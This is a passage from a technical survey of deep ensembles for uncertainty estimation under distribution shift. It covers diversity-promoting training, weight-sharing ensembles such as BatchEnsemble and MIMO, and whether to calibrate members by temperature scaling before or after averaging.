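When $D$ is the gap between the members' mean loss and the ensemble's loss, setting $\gamma = -1$ leaves only the ensemble's loss. This is joint training, which directly minimizes the loss one wants to reduce. Jeffares and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, argue that it produces a false kind of diversity. Suppose the target is 10 and two members predict 0 and 20. Their average is correct, so the ensemble's error is zero and training changes neither member,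 although each is off by 10. Errors that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new data, and there is even less reason to expect them to under shift. Abe and colleagues note that this failure also affects regression and small models, so it is not limited to confident classifiers.

Abe and colleagues also studied diversity that does not reduce the members' performance. From a pool of 304 trained networks, they formed more than 1,000 ensembles of four, matching members by performance. At the same mean member loss, ensembles with mixed architectures usually had a lower loss than ensembles with a single architecture. This agrees with the findings of Zaidi and colleagues and also held on shifted data, including ImageNet-C. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed little. Using better members helped much more than mixing architectures. The comparison does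 not control for the compute needed to train stronger networks.

### Unlabelled data and assumed shift

Rewarding disagreement on the training images is a problem because their labels are known and the members should agree on them. Two methods from 2022 therefore reward disagreement on unlabelled images from the new setting. Suppose every training X-ray with a certain disease also has a scanner marking. A network could fit the labels using either the marking or the lungs, and members with different seeds may all use the marking. On images from a hospital where the marking and the disease do not occur together, a network that uses the marking gives different answers from one that uses the lungs.

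*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), or DivDis, trains several output layers on top of a shared network. Each must fit the labelled training data, while a second term in the loss makes their predictions on the unlabelled images as close to statistically independent as possible. A small number of labels from the new setting then serves to choose the best output layer. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini and colleagues, 2022) trains networks one after another. With two classes, if the earlier network gives the first class probability $p_1$ on an unlabelled image and the new one gives it $p_2$, the new network's loss includes the term

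$$-\log\bigl(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\bigr).$$

If the first network gives 0.9, the second incurs a loss of 1.71 for also giving 0.9 and 0.20 for giving 0.1.

If two such networks always give opposite labels, exactly one is right on each image, so their mean accuracy is 50%. Averaging them is not an obvious way to get good predictions, so it makes sense that DivDis chooses between its output layers instead. The methods also need images from the new setting, unlike an ordinary deep ensemble. Abe and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that methods for increasing diversity had produced significant gains only with small networks or with additional training data.

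A 2026 proposal needs no data from the new setting. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train each member for a different assumed degree of shift. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the training data within some limit:

$$\min_\theta \max_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_n w_n \ell_n(\theta), \qquad 0 \le w_n \le \frac{1}{\delta}, \quad \sum_n w_n = N .$$

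The worst reweighting puts all the weight on the fraction $\delta$ of examples with the highest loss. In practice, each member learns only from the hardest fraction $\delta$ of each batch. Five members use evenly spaced values of $\delta$ from 0.5 to 1, so with batches of 128 images they learn from the hardest 64, 80, 96, 112 and all 128. The idea is that hard examples often come from groups that are rare in the training data and may be more common later.

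For each class, the method takes the range from the members' lowest to highest probability. The distributions that fit within these ranges form a credal set, and the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set measures epistemic uncertainty. To test this measure on unknown classes, Wang and colleagues trained 20 members on CIFAR-10. The measure was higher for a random photograph from Places365, a collection of scenes, than for a random CIFAR-10 image 92.7% of the time. For an ordinary deep ensemble, the figure was 90.0% with mutual information and 91.6% with the new measure. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the measure rather than the training.

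The range of assumed shifts also seems unlikely to explain the rest. With five members, the Places365 figure was 91.6% whether the lowest $\delta$ was 0.5 or 0.9. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but if the gain came from disagreement between different assumptions about shift, narrowing the range so much should have reduced it. The new training also made the ensemble more accurate on clean images (96.4% against 95.7%), so the comparison does not hold accuracy fixed. Training takes only about 5% longer than for an ordinary ensemble.

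The evidence about known classes under shift is more limited. On CIFAR-10-C, Wang and colleagues tested how well uncertainty separates corrupted images from clean ones, which does not show whether confidence matches accuracy on the corrupted ones. Their test on tissue slides for cancer diagnosis was more useful. The networks were trained on slides from three hospitals that used one make of scanner and tested on slides from two hospitals with other makes. When the most uncertain slides were set aside, the new ensemble was more accurate on the rest, on average, than an ordinary deep ensemble, so the method is promising for deciding which cases to send to a doctor. The new ensemble's better ECE, 0.38% against 0.51%, was measured on clean CIFAR-10 images and does not show how well calibrated it is on the slides.

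## Cheaper ensembles that share weights or training runs

An ensemble of $M$ independent networks needs $M$ times as much training computation, memory and prediction computation as one network. Memory matters most when a model must fit on a portable scanner, while prediction time matters more to a hospital that processes thousands of images a day. Making the members share weights or a training run usually reduces one or two of the three requirements, but members that share more may also make more of the same mistakes.

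Thuy and Benoit (2024) measured all three resource requirements for a small image classifier in *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles*. The table gives them as multiples of a single network's requirements.

| | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 8 members | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble, 8 members | 1 | 8 | 8 |
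| BatchEnsemble, 8 members | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each layer one weight matrix $W$ that all members share. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, because each of its entries is the product of one number from $r_i$ and one from $s_i$.

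A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights. Each member adds two vectors of 512 numbers, so four members add 4,096, an increase of 1.6%. Four separate layers would need 1,048,576 weights. The saving is smaller in narrow layers. For $M$ members and a square layer of width $n$, the increase is $2M/n$, or 62.5% for ten members and a width of 32.

The computer never has to build the matrices $W_i$, because

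$$W_i^\top x = s_i \circ \bigl(W^\top (r_i \circ x)\bigr).$$

Each member rescales the layer's inputs, applies the shared weights $W$ and rescales the outputs, so $M$ copies of an image can go through the network as one batch. This takes $M$ times as many multiplications by $W$, so it saves time only if the hardware would otherwise be partly idle. Thuy and Benoit's hardware would have been, because their network had only 80,865 weights. With a network of 36 million weights, *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reported 2.55 milliseconds per image for a four-member BatchEnsemble and 2.54 for four separate networks.

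The saving in training time also varies. Wen and colleagues divided each batch among the members and trained for 50% longer to compensate. Zamyatin and colleagues showed every example to every member, and training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for a deep ensemble and 15 for a single network.

On clean CIFAR-100 images, Wen and colleagues found accuracies of 78.3% for a single network, 80.3% for a four-member BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for an ensemble of four independent networks. The expected calibration errors were 9.3%, 8.9% and 6.8%. BatchEnsemble therefore had about three quarters of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy, but only about a sixth of its gain in calibration. They trained both BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout for 50% longer, but dropout reached only 78.9% accuracy, so longer training does not explain all of BatchEnsemble's accuracy gain.

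BatchEnsemble came closer to the full ensemble when data were scarce. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, both reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for a single network. Wen and colleagues suggest that weights stay closer to their starting values when a network is large relative to its training data, so members that start with different weights stay different. If so, BatchEnsemble should work best in very large networks.

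### MIMO

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) trains several subnetworks inside one network. With three subnetworks, the first layer takes three images at once and the last layer makes three predictions. During training the images are independent random draws, such as a dog, a truck and a frog, and each output has to classify its own image. Features of the truck don't help classify the dog, so the network gradually separates into parts that each handle one image. At prediction time, MIMO takes three copies of the same image and averages the three predictions.

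Only the first and last layers grow, which increased the number of weights from 36.479 to 36.492 million in tests by Havasi and colleagues. When they changed one input and held the others fixed, almost every hidden unit responded to only one input. As a control, they trained a network with three outputs but a single shared input, and its outputs gave nearly identical predictions.

MIMO needs spare capacity because its subnetworks have to fit into a network designed for one. Earlier work found that pruning can often remove 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy, which suggests room for three or four subnetworks. As Havasi and colleagues added subnetworks, each one became less accurate, and their averaged predictions were best with two to four. Stronger weight penalties, which reduce the usable capacity, hurt MIMO more than an ordinary network.

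A standard 50-layer residual network lacked the capacity for even two independent MIMO subnetworks on ImageNet, so Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training. This lets the subnetworks share features but also makes them more alike. In Thuy and Benoit's much smaller network, MIMO was less accurate than a single network (96.6% against 97.7%).

MIMO mainly saves memory and prediction time. Havasi and colleagues trained it for more epochs and repeated each example within a batch, so training took about as much compute as training a full ensemble.

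### Packed and hyper-batch ensembles

*Packed ensembles* are, in effect, several narrow networks run side by side as one. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) does this with grouped convolutions, which divide a layer's channels into groups and connect each output only to inputs in its own group. Splitting 512 channels into four groups of 128 reduces the number of weights per filter position from 262,144 to $4 \times 128^2 = 65{,}536$.

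*Hyper-batch ensembles*, by Wenzel and colleagues, extend BatchEnsemble so that members can also differ in hyperparameters such as weight decay. Each layer has a second shared matrix, whose contribution to a member's weights depends on that member's hyperparameters. This roughly doubles memory and training time. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, mean accuracy was similar to BatchEnsemble's, but accuracy on the worst corruptions was usually higher.

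### Snapshots and fast geometric ensembles

Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, collect all the members from a single training run. They vary the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, in $M$ cycles. At step $t$ of $T$ it is

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\frac{\pi\,\bigl((t-1) \bmod \lceil T/M\rceil\bigr)}{\lceil T/M\rceil} + 1\right).$$

Within each cycle, the learning rate falls from $\alpha_0$ to almost zero, and the network settles into a local optimum. The method saves a copy of the network there, then raises the rate again to push the network out. A run of 300 epochs with six cycles gives a copy every 50 epochs. Training takes no more compute than for a single network, but storing and running the copies takes as much memory and compute as for any other ensemble of that size.

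With a 40-layer network on CIFAR-100, six snapshots had an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 24.4% for a single network. Six copies saved during an ordinary training run had an error rate of 24.6%, so the gain depended on the cycles. Starting each cycle from new random weights gave 22.5%. Those networks differed more from each other, but 50 epochs were too few to train them well, and they would eventually do better than the snapshots with a larger training budget. Huang and colleagues judged their snapshots to be about as good as two fully trained independent networks. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs in total, two cycles reduced the error rate from 24.0% to 23.3%, while three cycles left it at 24.0%.

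These tests used only clean images. Fort and colleagues found that copies from one run mostly predict the same labels, which suggests that snapshots would help less under shift. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) describes the underlying problem, which is that early snapshots tend to be less accurate and late ones highly correlated. Thuy and Benoit saw both effects when they trained eight snapshots to recognise five industrial parts and tested them on ten parts absent from the training data. A few early snapshots often disagreed with the ensemble's prediction, but most of the others rarely did.

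Fast geometric ensembling starts from an already trained network and uses much shorter cycles. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) found that a simple curve of low loss connects two independently trained networks, although the loss is high on the straight line between them. On CIFAR-100, averaging one endpoint with a network 40% of the way along the curve gave the same accuracy as averaging both endpoints. This suggested that usefully different networks lie close to a trained one. Five extra epochs of short cycles reduced a pretrained network's ImageNet error rate by 0.56 points.

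In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended the curves to larger regions of low loss. They report that ensembles drawn from these regions outperformed deep ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shift. So ensemble members do not always have to come from separate runs, which fits the good results of SGLD on corrupted images.

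### Results on corrupted images

Havasi and colleagues compared most of the weight-sharing designs in one setup, a wide 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. TreeNet's members share the early layers but have separate later layers. The thin ensemble has four independent networks with half the usual number of filters. Prediction time is in milliseconds per image.

| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | Time |
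|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 8.6% | 51.4% | 2.700 | 23.9% | 0.63 |
| One input, 3 outputs | 79.5% | 0.834 | 4.8% | 52.1% | 2.339 | 15.6% | 0.64 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 82.0% | 0.690 | 2.2% | 53.7% | 2.284 | 12.9% | 0.64 |
| TreeNet, 3 members | 80.8% | 0.777 | 4.7% | 53.5% | 2.295 | 17.6% | 0.96 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 81.5% | 0.740 | 5.6% | 54.1% | 2.490 | 19.1% | 2.55 |
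| Thin ensemble, 4 members | 81.5% | 0.694 | 1.7% | 53.7% | 2.190 | 11.1% | 0.82 |
| Full ensemble, 4 members | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.1% | 54.1% | 2.270 | 13.8% | 2.54 |

On corrupted images, MIMO was about as well calibrated as the full ensemble and took a quarter of the time. But the network with one input and three outputs achieved most of the same improvement in NLL, even though its outputs hardly differ and averaging them can't help much. Much of MIMO's advantage over the single network must therefore come from something other than averaging different predictions. Longer training may be part of it, since MIMO and the network with one input and three outputs trained for 250 epochs and the single network for 200.

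On corrupted ImageNet images, the control did slightly worse than a single network, so MIMO's gains there are better evidence that averaging helps. MIMO's accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.1% for a four-member ensemble and 40.5% for a single network, though MIMO trained for 150 epochs and the others for 90. MIMO was no better calibrated than a single network. Its ECE was 10.6%, compared with 10.5% for a single network, 11.0% for BatchEnsemble and 5.1% for the four-member ensemble.

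### Whether BatchEnsemble's members differ on images

Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble hardly behaves like an ensemble. On CIFAR-10 images at the highest corruption severity, its accuracy (54.7%) and ECE (30.8%) were within two points of a single network's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between its members was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for a deep ensemble. In a small network trained on MNIST, the members almost always predicted the same label, even on corrupted digits and pictures of clothing, and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

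Their explanation starts from how little freedom the members have. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, always gives a matrix of rank one. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and two members have the same weight from the first input to the first output. If the second member's weights from the first input to the second output and from the second input to the first output are twice the first member's, its weight from the second input to the second output must be four times as large. Independent members have no such constraint. The constraint does not prove that the members must make similar predictions, because rescaling or reversing a few units can change a network's output considerably.

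Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the better results of Wen and colleagues largely to larger networks and longer training. The hyper-batch experiments of Wenzel and colleagues, which use the same kind of shared weights, support the explanation about network size. On CIFAR-100 with a 20-layer network, the ratio of disagreement to error rate was 0.16 for hyper-batch members and 1.18 for independent ones. With a much wider network, the hyper-batch ratio rose to 1.00.

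Network size cannot be the whole explanation. Thuy and Benoit's network was tiny, yet its BatchEnsemble members disagreed about as much as independent networks on the unfamiliar parts. The task had only five classes, so even this small network may have had spare capacity, but MIMO's poor accuracy in the same network suggests that it did not.

Another possible cause is how the members are initialized. Wen and colleagues recommend initializing $r_i$ and $s_i$ with random values of $+1$ and $-1$, which makes the members' weight matrices uncorrelated at first. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the values from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The expected square of such a value is 1.25, so the cosine similarity between two members' weights starts at about $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$. The similarity was near 1 after training on MNIST, so training brought the members closer together. The published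 comparisons change the network, the data and the training length at the same time, so we can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

### Tabular data

BatchEnsemble has done better on tabular data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) compared it with deep ensembles, dropout and single networks on five tabular datasets. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and both kinds of ensemble had ten members. To create a shift, they moved every training example in the top or bottom 2.5% of either of the two most influential numerical features to the test set.

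In the three classification tasks, BatchEnsemble matched or beat deep ensembles under this shift. It scored best on every uncertainty metric when predicting incomes from census data, and had the best NLL when diagnosing breast cancer. In a task on vowel sounds, it tied with the deep ensemble for the best Brier score and ECE.

The shift was fairly mild. If the two features are independent, about $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of all examples lie in one of the tails. The test set contained about 20% of the data, so roughly half of it was in-distribution. A method could therefore have a good average score despite performing badly on the tail examples.

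The shift had the clearest effect on predictions of California house prices. With prices scaled from 0 to 1, the root mean squared error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for both kinds of ensemble, and to 0.54 for dropout and single networks. The deep ensemble had the best NLL, with BatchEnsemble close behind. The variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble's members therefore reacted to the shift much less strongly, but their variance was arguably more accurate, since it was closer to the ensembles' mean squared error of about 0.03.

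The single network still had the best-calibrated prediction intervals on the shifted house prices. These calibration scores depend on how many prices fall outside an interval, not how far outside, so a few enormous errors hardly affect them.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble performs poorly on images because convolutional networks already reuse weights across an image, which makes it harder for members to differ. They acknowledge that this does not explain the near-identical members on MNIST, where the network had no convolutions. It also does not fit Thuy and Benoit's convolutional network, whose members did differ.

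### Which savings cost the most robustness

The table shows how much each design in Havasi and colleagues' comparison improved NLL over a single network on corrupted images, as a share of the full ensemble's improvement. A negative value means the design did worse than a single network.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, several outputs | 34% | 84% | −24% |
| BatchEnsemble | 13% | 49% | 10% |
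| TreeNet | 34% | 94% | 70% |
| MIMO | 51% | 97% | 81% |
| Thin ensemble | 88% | 119% | – |

BatchEnsemble, whose members share nearly all their weights, loses the most robustness on images. It kept at least 78% of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy on each of the three corrupted datasets, so the loss is mainly in the predicted probabilities. Members that seldom disagree would explain this, since averaging lowers confidence only where members disagree. In that case, the accuracy gain may come partly from longer training.

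This comparison does not include snapshot ensembles, so it is less certain how much performance they lose under corruption. They save training time but not prediction time, so they are a poor choice for a model that will make millions of predictions.

The thin ensemble is the simplest design, but it kept the most robustness, at least on the two CIFAR datasets. Making the members smaller reduced robustness less than making them share weights. Halving the number of filters removes about three quarters of a network's weights, so four thin networks together are about as large as one ordinary network. The four thin networks took 0.82 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.63 for a single network and 2.54 for the full ensemble.

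Thin ensembles also depend on spare capacity, and Havasi and colleagues give no ImageNet results for them. The way the members are shrunk may matter too. Wen and colleagues tested an ensemble of four independent, shallower networks, with 14 layers each instead of 32. It reached 79.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 80.3% for BatchEnsemble.

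## Calibrating members before or after averaging

Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. So deep ensembles can deserve their common reputation as the best-calibrated method under shift, even though Rahaman and Thiery, and also Wu and Gales, found ensembles that were worse calibrated than their own members. Changing the members' confidence before averaging, for example by temperature scaling, also affects the ensemble's calibration.

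### Overconfident members and calibrated members

Wu and Gales trained ten networks for each of four architectures on CIFAR-100 and held out 5,000 training images for calibration. The last column gives the ECE after they fitted one temperature to the averaged probabilities.

| | Accuracy, members | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, members | ECE, ensemble | ECE, ensemble scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
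| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 11.6% | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Wide residual network | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

LeNet, a small, old design, was nearly calibrated before averaging, which quadrupled its ECE. The DenseNets were very overconfident, and averaging removed most of their calibration error. But these networks differ in much more than calibration, so the comparison alone does not prove that calibration caused the different results.

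Rahaman and Thiery trained residual networks on the full CIFAR-100 training set and averaged the networks' predictions twice, once without calibration and once after fitting a separate temperature to each network, so only the calibration differed.

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members, unscaled | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.170 | 0.411 |
| Ensemble of unscaled members | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
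| Members, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.070 | 0.396 |
| Ensemble of scaled members | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Averaged first, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Scaling the members improved their calibration but worsened the ensemble's. The scaled members' mean confidence is at most 72.9% (their accuracy plus their ECE), and the ensemble's mean confidence cannot exceed theirs. The ensemble's accuracy is 78.4%, so it is underconfident by at least 5.5 points on average. Its NLL and Brier score also got worse, so the problem is not an artefact of ECE's binning.

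### One temperature for the whole ensemble

The last row of that table is the remedy Rahaman and Thiery recommend, which they call pool-then-calibrate. It averages the members' probabilities first and then fits a single temperature $T$ to the result:

$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{\bar p(k \mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_j \bar p(j \mid x)^{1/T}} .$$

This leaves the predicted labels unchanged. One can also divide every member's logits by the same $T$, chosen to minimize the averaged prediction's loss. The two versions performed about equally well. In the second, the best $T$ left each member slightly overconfident, and averaging lowered the ensemble's confidence to about the right level.

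Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, also advise against calibrating members individually. They used 500 held-out CIFAR-10 images to calibrate an ensemble of four networks. The ensemble's ECE was 0.9% without scaling, 1.2% with a separate temperature for each member and 0.6% with a shared temperature. However, in graph classification, one of their four tasks, the shared temperature could also make ECE worse. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

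Fitting a shared temperature still requires enough held-out data. When Fredsgaard and Schmidt fitted it on 50 images, the mean NLL rose from 0.129 to 0.544, but with 250 images the problem disappeared. A likely reason for the rise is that an ensemble with 96% accuracy has about a one-in-eight chance of classifying all 50 images correctly. The NLL on those images is then lowest with a temperature near zero, which makes every prediction almost certain.

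The loss used to fit the temperatures also matters. Wu and Gales chose temperatures that minimised ECE instead of NLL, which reduced the DenseNet-100 ensemble's ECE but raised its NLL from 0.670 to 0.685. They also tried six temperatures, one for each range of confidence, which lowered DenseNet-100's ECE to 1.3% but slightly raised DenseNet-121's.

### Mixup and label smoothing

Some training methods lower the members' confidence before anyone fits a temperature. Mixup does this because it trains on blended labels, which are seldom fully certain. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested mixup on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with deep ensembles, BatchEnsemble and Monte Carlo dropout. Mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated. Single networks trained with mixup were already underconfident, and averaging their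 predictions widened the gap between confidence and accuracy. Label smoothing had a similar effect, especially when it moved 20% or more of the probability away from the true class.

The proposed remedy, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy with confidence for every class on validation images and switches mixup off for any class whose accuracy exceeds its confidence. On CIFAR-10, cars and ships received mixup in less than 10% of the passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%. BatchEnsemble's ECE was less than a fifth of its value with ordinary mixup, and no ensemble lost more than 0.2 points of accuracy.

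Fitting a temperature after averaging is simpler, because it needs no change to training. Rahaman and Thiery tested it on ensembles of 30 networks trained with mixup on small datasets. On 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, averaging raised the ECE from 5.4% to 17.8%, and fitting one temperature then reduced it to 2.1%. On 5,000 retinal images from diabetic patients, averaging raised the ECE from 3.0% to 4.9%, and fitting a temperature reduced it to 2.9%.

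It also worked in their test on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where averaging had more than doubled the ECE. One temperature reduced the ECE from 15.1% to 1.7% and improved the NLL and Brier score. But this ensemble was still underconfident on the noisy images, so a correction that raised confidence on clean images also helped on noisy ones. The same correction may not help under more severe shift. Wen and colleagues observed that models trained with mixup tend to become overconfident as corruption increases.

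### Natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether to calibrate members before or after averaging, using eight image classification tasks in which the shift came from real differences between data sources.

| Task | What changes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | Scanner | 4 |
| Disease in chest X-rays | Scanner, patients, disease rate | 2 |
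| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | Equipment, patients, disease rate | 5 |
| Tissue slides | Hospital and staining | 2 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | Location, frequency of each species | 182 |
| Living17 | Subtypes within each class | 17 |
| Entity30 | Subtypes within each class | 30 |
| DomainNet | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings and other image types | 345 |

For each task they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four or five large pretrained models. They repeated this with five training losses, which gave 420 models. They formed ensembles from random sets of three, keeping pretrained models separate from those trained from scratch. The members therefore differed in architecture or pretraining, not only in random seed as in a standard deep ensemble.

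Ensembles were better calibrated than their members on shifted data with every calibration method tested, whether it was applied before or after averaging. Temperature scaling each member before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the average. On in-distribution data, scaling the average gave the lower ECE in five of the eight tasks: mammograms, chest X-rays, retinopathy, Living17 and Entity30. The advice to calibrate after averaging came mostly from in-distribution tests, so it is a poor guide for a model that will face a substantial shift. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models were much better calibrated than ensembles trained from scratch, so pretraining may matter more than whether calibration comes before or after averaging.

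The study is a limited guide to ordinary deep ensembles. Members with different architectures may disagree more than members with different seeds, and averaging would then lower confidence further. ECE also rose with ensemble size in an experiment by Rahaman and Thiery with underconfident members, from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. Calibrating members first might therefore leave an ensemble of ten more underconfident than an ensemble of three.

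### Why the better order depends on the shift

We can illustrate this trade-off with the same two-class network used earlier to show why a temperature fitted on clean images fails under blur. Its confidence was 0.98 and its accuracy 0.90 on clean images, compared with 0.95 and 0.70 on blurred ones. Suppose an ensemble has three such networks, and one of them disagrees with the other two on 10% of the clean images and 30% of the blurred ones. Suppose also that when they disagree, the majority is right 80% of the time on clean images and 70% of the time on blurred ones. The ensemble's accuracy is then 0.92 on clean images and 0.74 on blurred ones.

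If every member has confidence $c$, the ensemble's confidence is $c$ when they agree and $(1+c)/3$ when they split. Calibrating each member on clean images requires a temperature of 1.82, which lowers $c$ to 0.90. Calibrating the ensemble requires a shared temperature of only 1.36, which leaves $c$ at 0.95, because averaging also lowers the ensemble's confidence when members split.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, unscaled | Confidence, members calibrated first | Confidence, ensemble calibrated |
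|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred images | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Calibrating the members first makes the ensemble 5 points underconfident on clean images and 3 points overconfident on blurred ones. Calibrating the ensemble after averaging gives a calibration error of zero on clean images and 8 points on blurred ones. The first method does better under blur only because it lowers confidence more, which happens to offset some of the overconfidence that blur causes. With a much milder blur, calibrating the ensemble after averaging would still be better.

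The same reasoning may explain a result about calibrating with unrelated images. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, and labelled each as equally likely to belong to every class. These labels reward low confidence, which raises the fitted temperature. For single models, this improved calibration under shift in every task, even on medical images, though it often worsened calibration on in-distribution data. For ensembles, it often worsened calibration on both in-distribution and shifted data, including shifted retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides. Averaging has already lowered an ensemble's confidence, so lowering it further can make the ensemble underconfident.

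### Combining a standard and a robust model

Calibration can also affect which label the ensemble predicts. Some robust training methods make a model more accurate on shifted data but less accurate on in-distribution data. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022), Kumar, Ma and colleagues calibrate a standard model and a robust model separately on in-distribution data, then average their predictions.

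The reason for calibrating first is easiest to see with two classes, where the average of two models that disagree always follows the more confident one. Suppose that on a scan from the familiar hospital, the standard model gives one diagnosis with a confidence of 0.95 and the robust model gives the other with 0.80. If both are calibrated, the average follows the standard model, which is more likely to be right. But if the robust model were overconfident and gave 0.99, the average would follow it even though it is right less often.

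Neither model is likely to stay calibrated on scans from a new hospital. The average can still be accurate if the model more likely to be right remains the more confident one, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. This fails if, for example, the standard model is confident but wrong because it relies on a scanner marking that now appears with the wrong diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues found that their method can reduce the tradeoff between the two kinds of accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues cite that work as evidence that combining diverse calibrated models improves both robustness and calibration.

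### Choosing an order

If new data will closely resemble the calibration data, the evidence favours averaging first and then fitting one temperature by minimising NLL on at least a few hundred held-out examples. This matters most when the members were trained with mixup or strong label smoothing. If a substantial shift is likely and no labelled examples of it exist, it is better to calibrate each member first with ordinary temperature scaling, without adding unrelated images. A hospital that sends every scan classified with confidence below 0.9 to a radiologist would then refer more familiar scans than necessary, but would get fewer overconfident diagnoses on unfamiliar ones.

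With a few hundred labelled scans from the new hospital, one could fit the ensemble's temperature directly instead of relying on this guess. Without such labels, neither order guarantees good calibration, and Gillis and Trappenberg still list calibration under shift among the field's open problems. Calibrating members first also adds caution only if the members disagree. If they always give the same probabilities, both orders lead to the same temperature and the same confidence, however wrong the members are on the new scans.

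## Ensembles against single models of equal accuracy or cost

Most of the tests so far compare an ensemble with a single network the same size as one of its members. Other studies use a single network that is as accurate as the ensemble on in-distribution data, or one that takes the same amount of compute.

### The accuracy trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. For the 78 models with standard training, they plotted accuracy on shifted images against accuracy on the original test set. One shifted set was ImageNetV2, which contains newer photographs collected by the original procedure. Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2, but the points lay almost exactly on a line, so a model's accuracy on the original test set was enough to predict its accuracy on ImageNetV2.

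This matters when judging whether a method makes models robust. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but only because it started so far ahead. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fit the trend $\beta$ to standard models and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\bigr).$$

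A model on the trend line has an effective robustness of zero. On shifts of this kind, the main exceptions among the most accurate models were trained on much more data, and they were only about one to two points above the line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the method to more than 3,000 models and several other datasets. For CIFAR-10 models, the linear fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99 on both CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, which has the same classes but takes its images from ImageNet. Changing the hyperparameters, training time or amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it.

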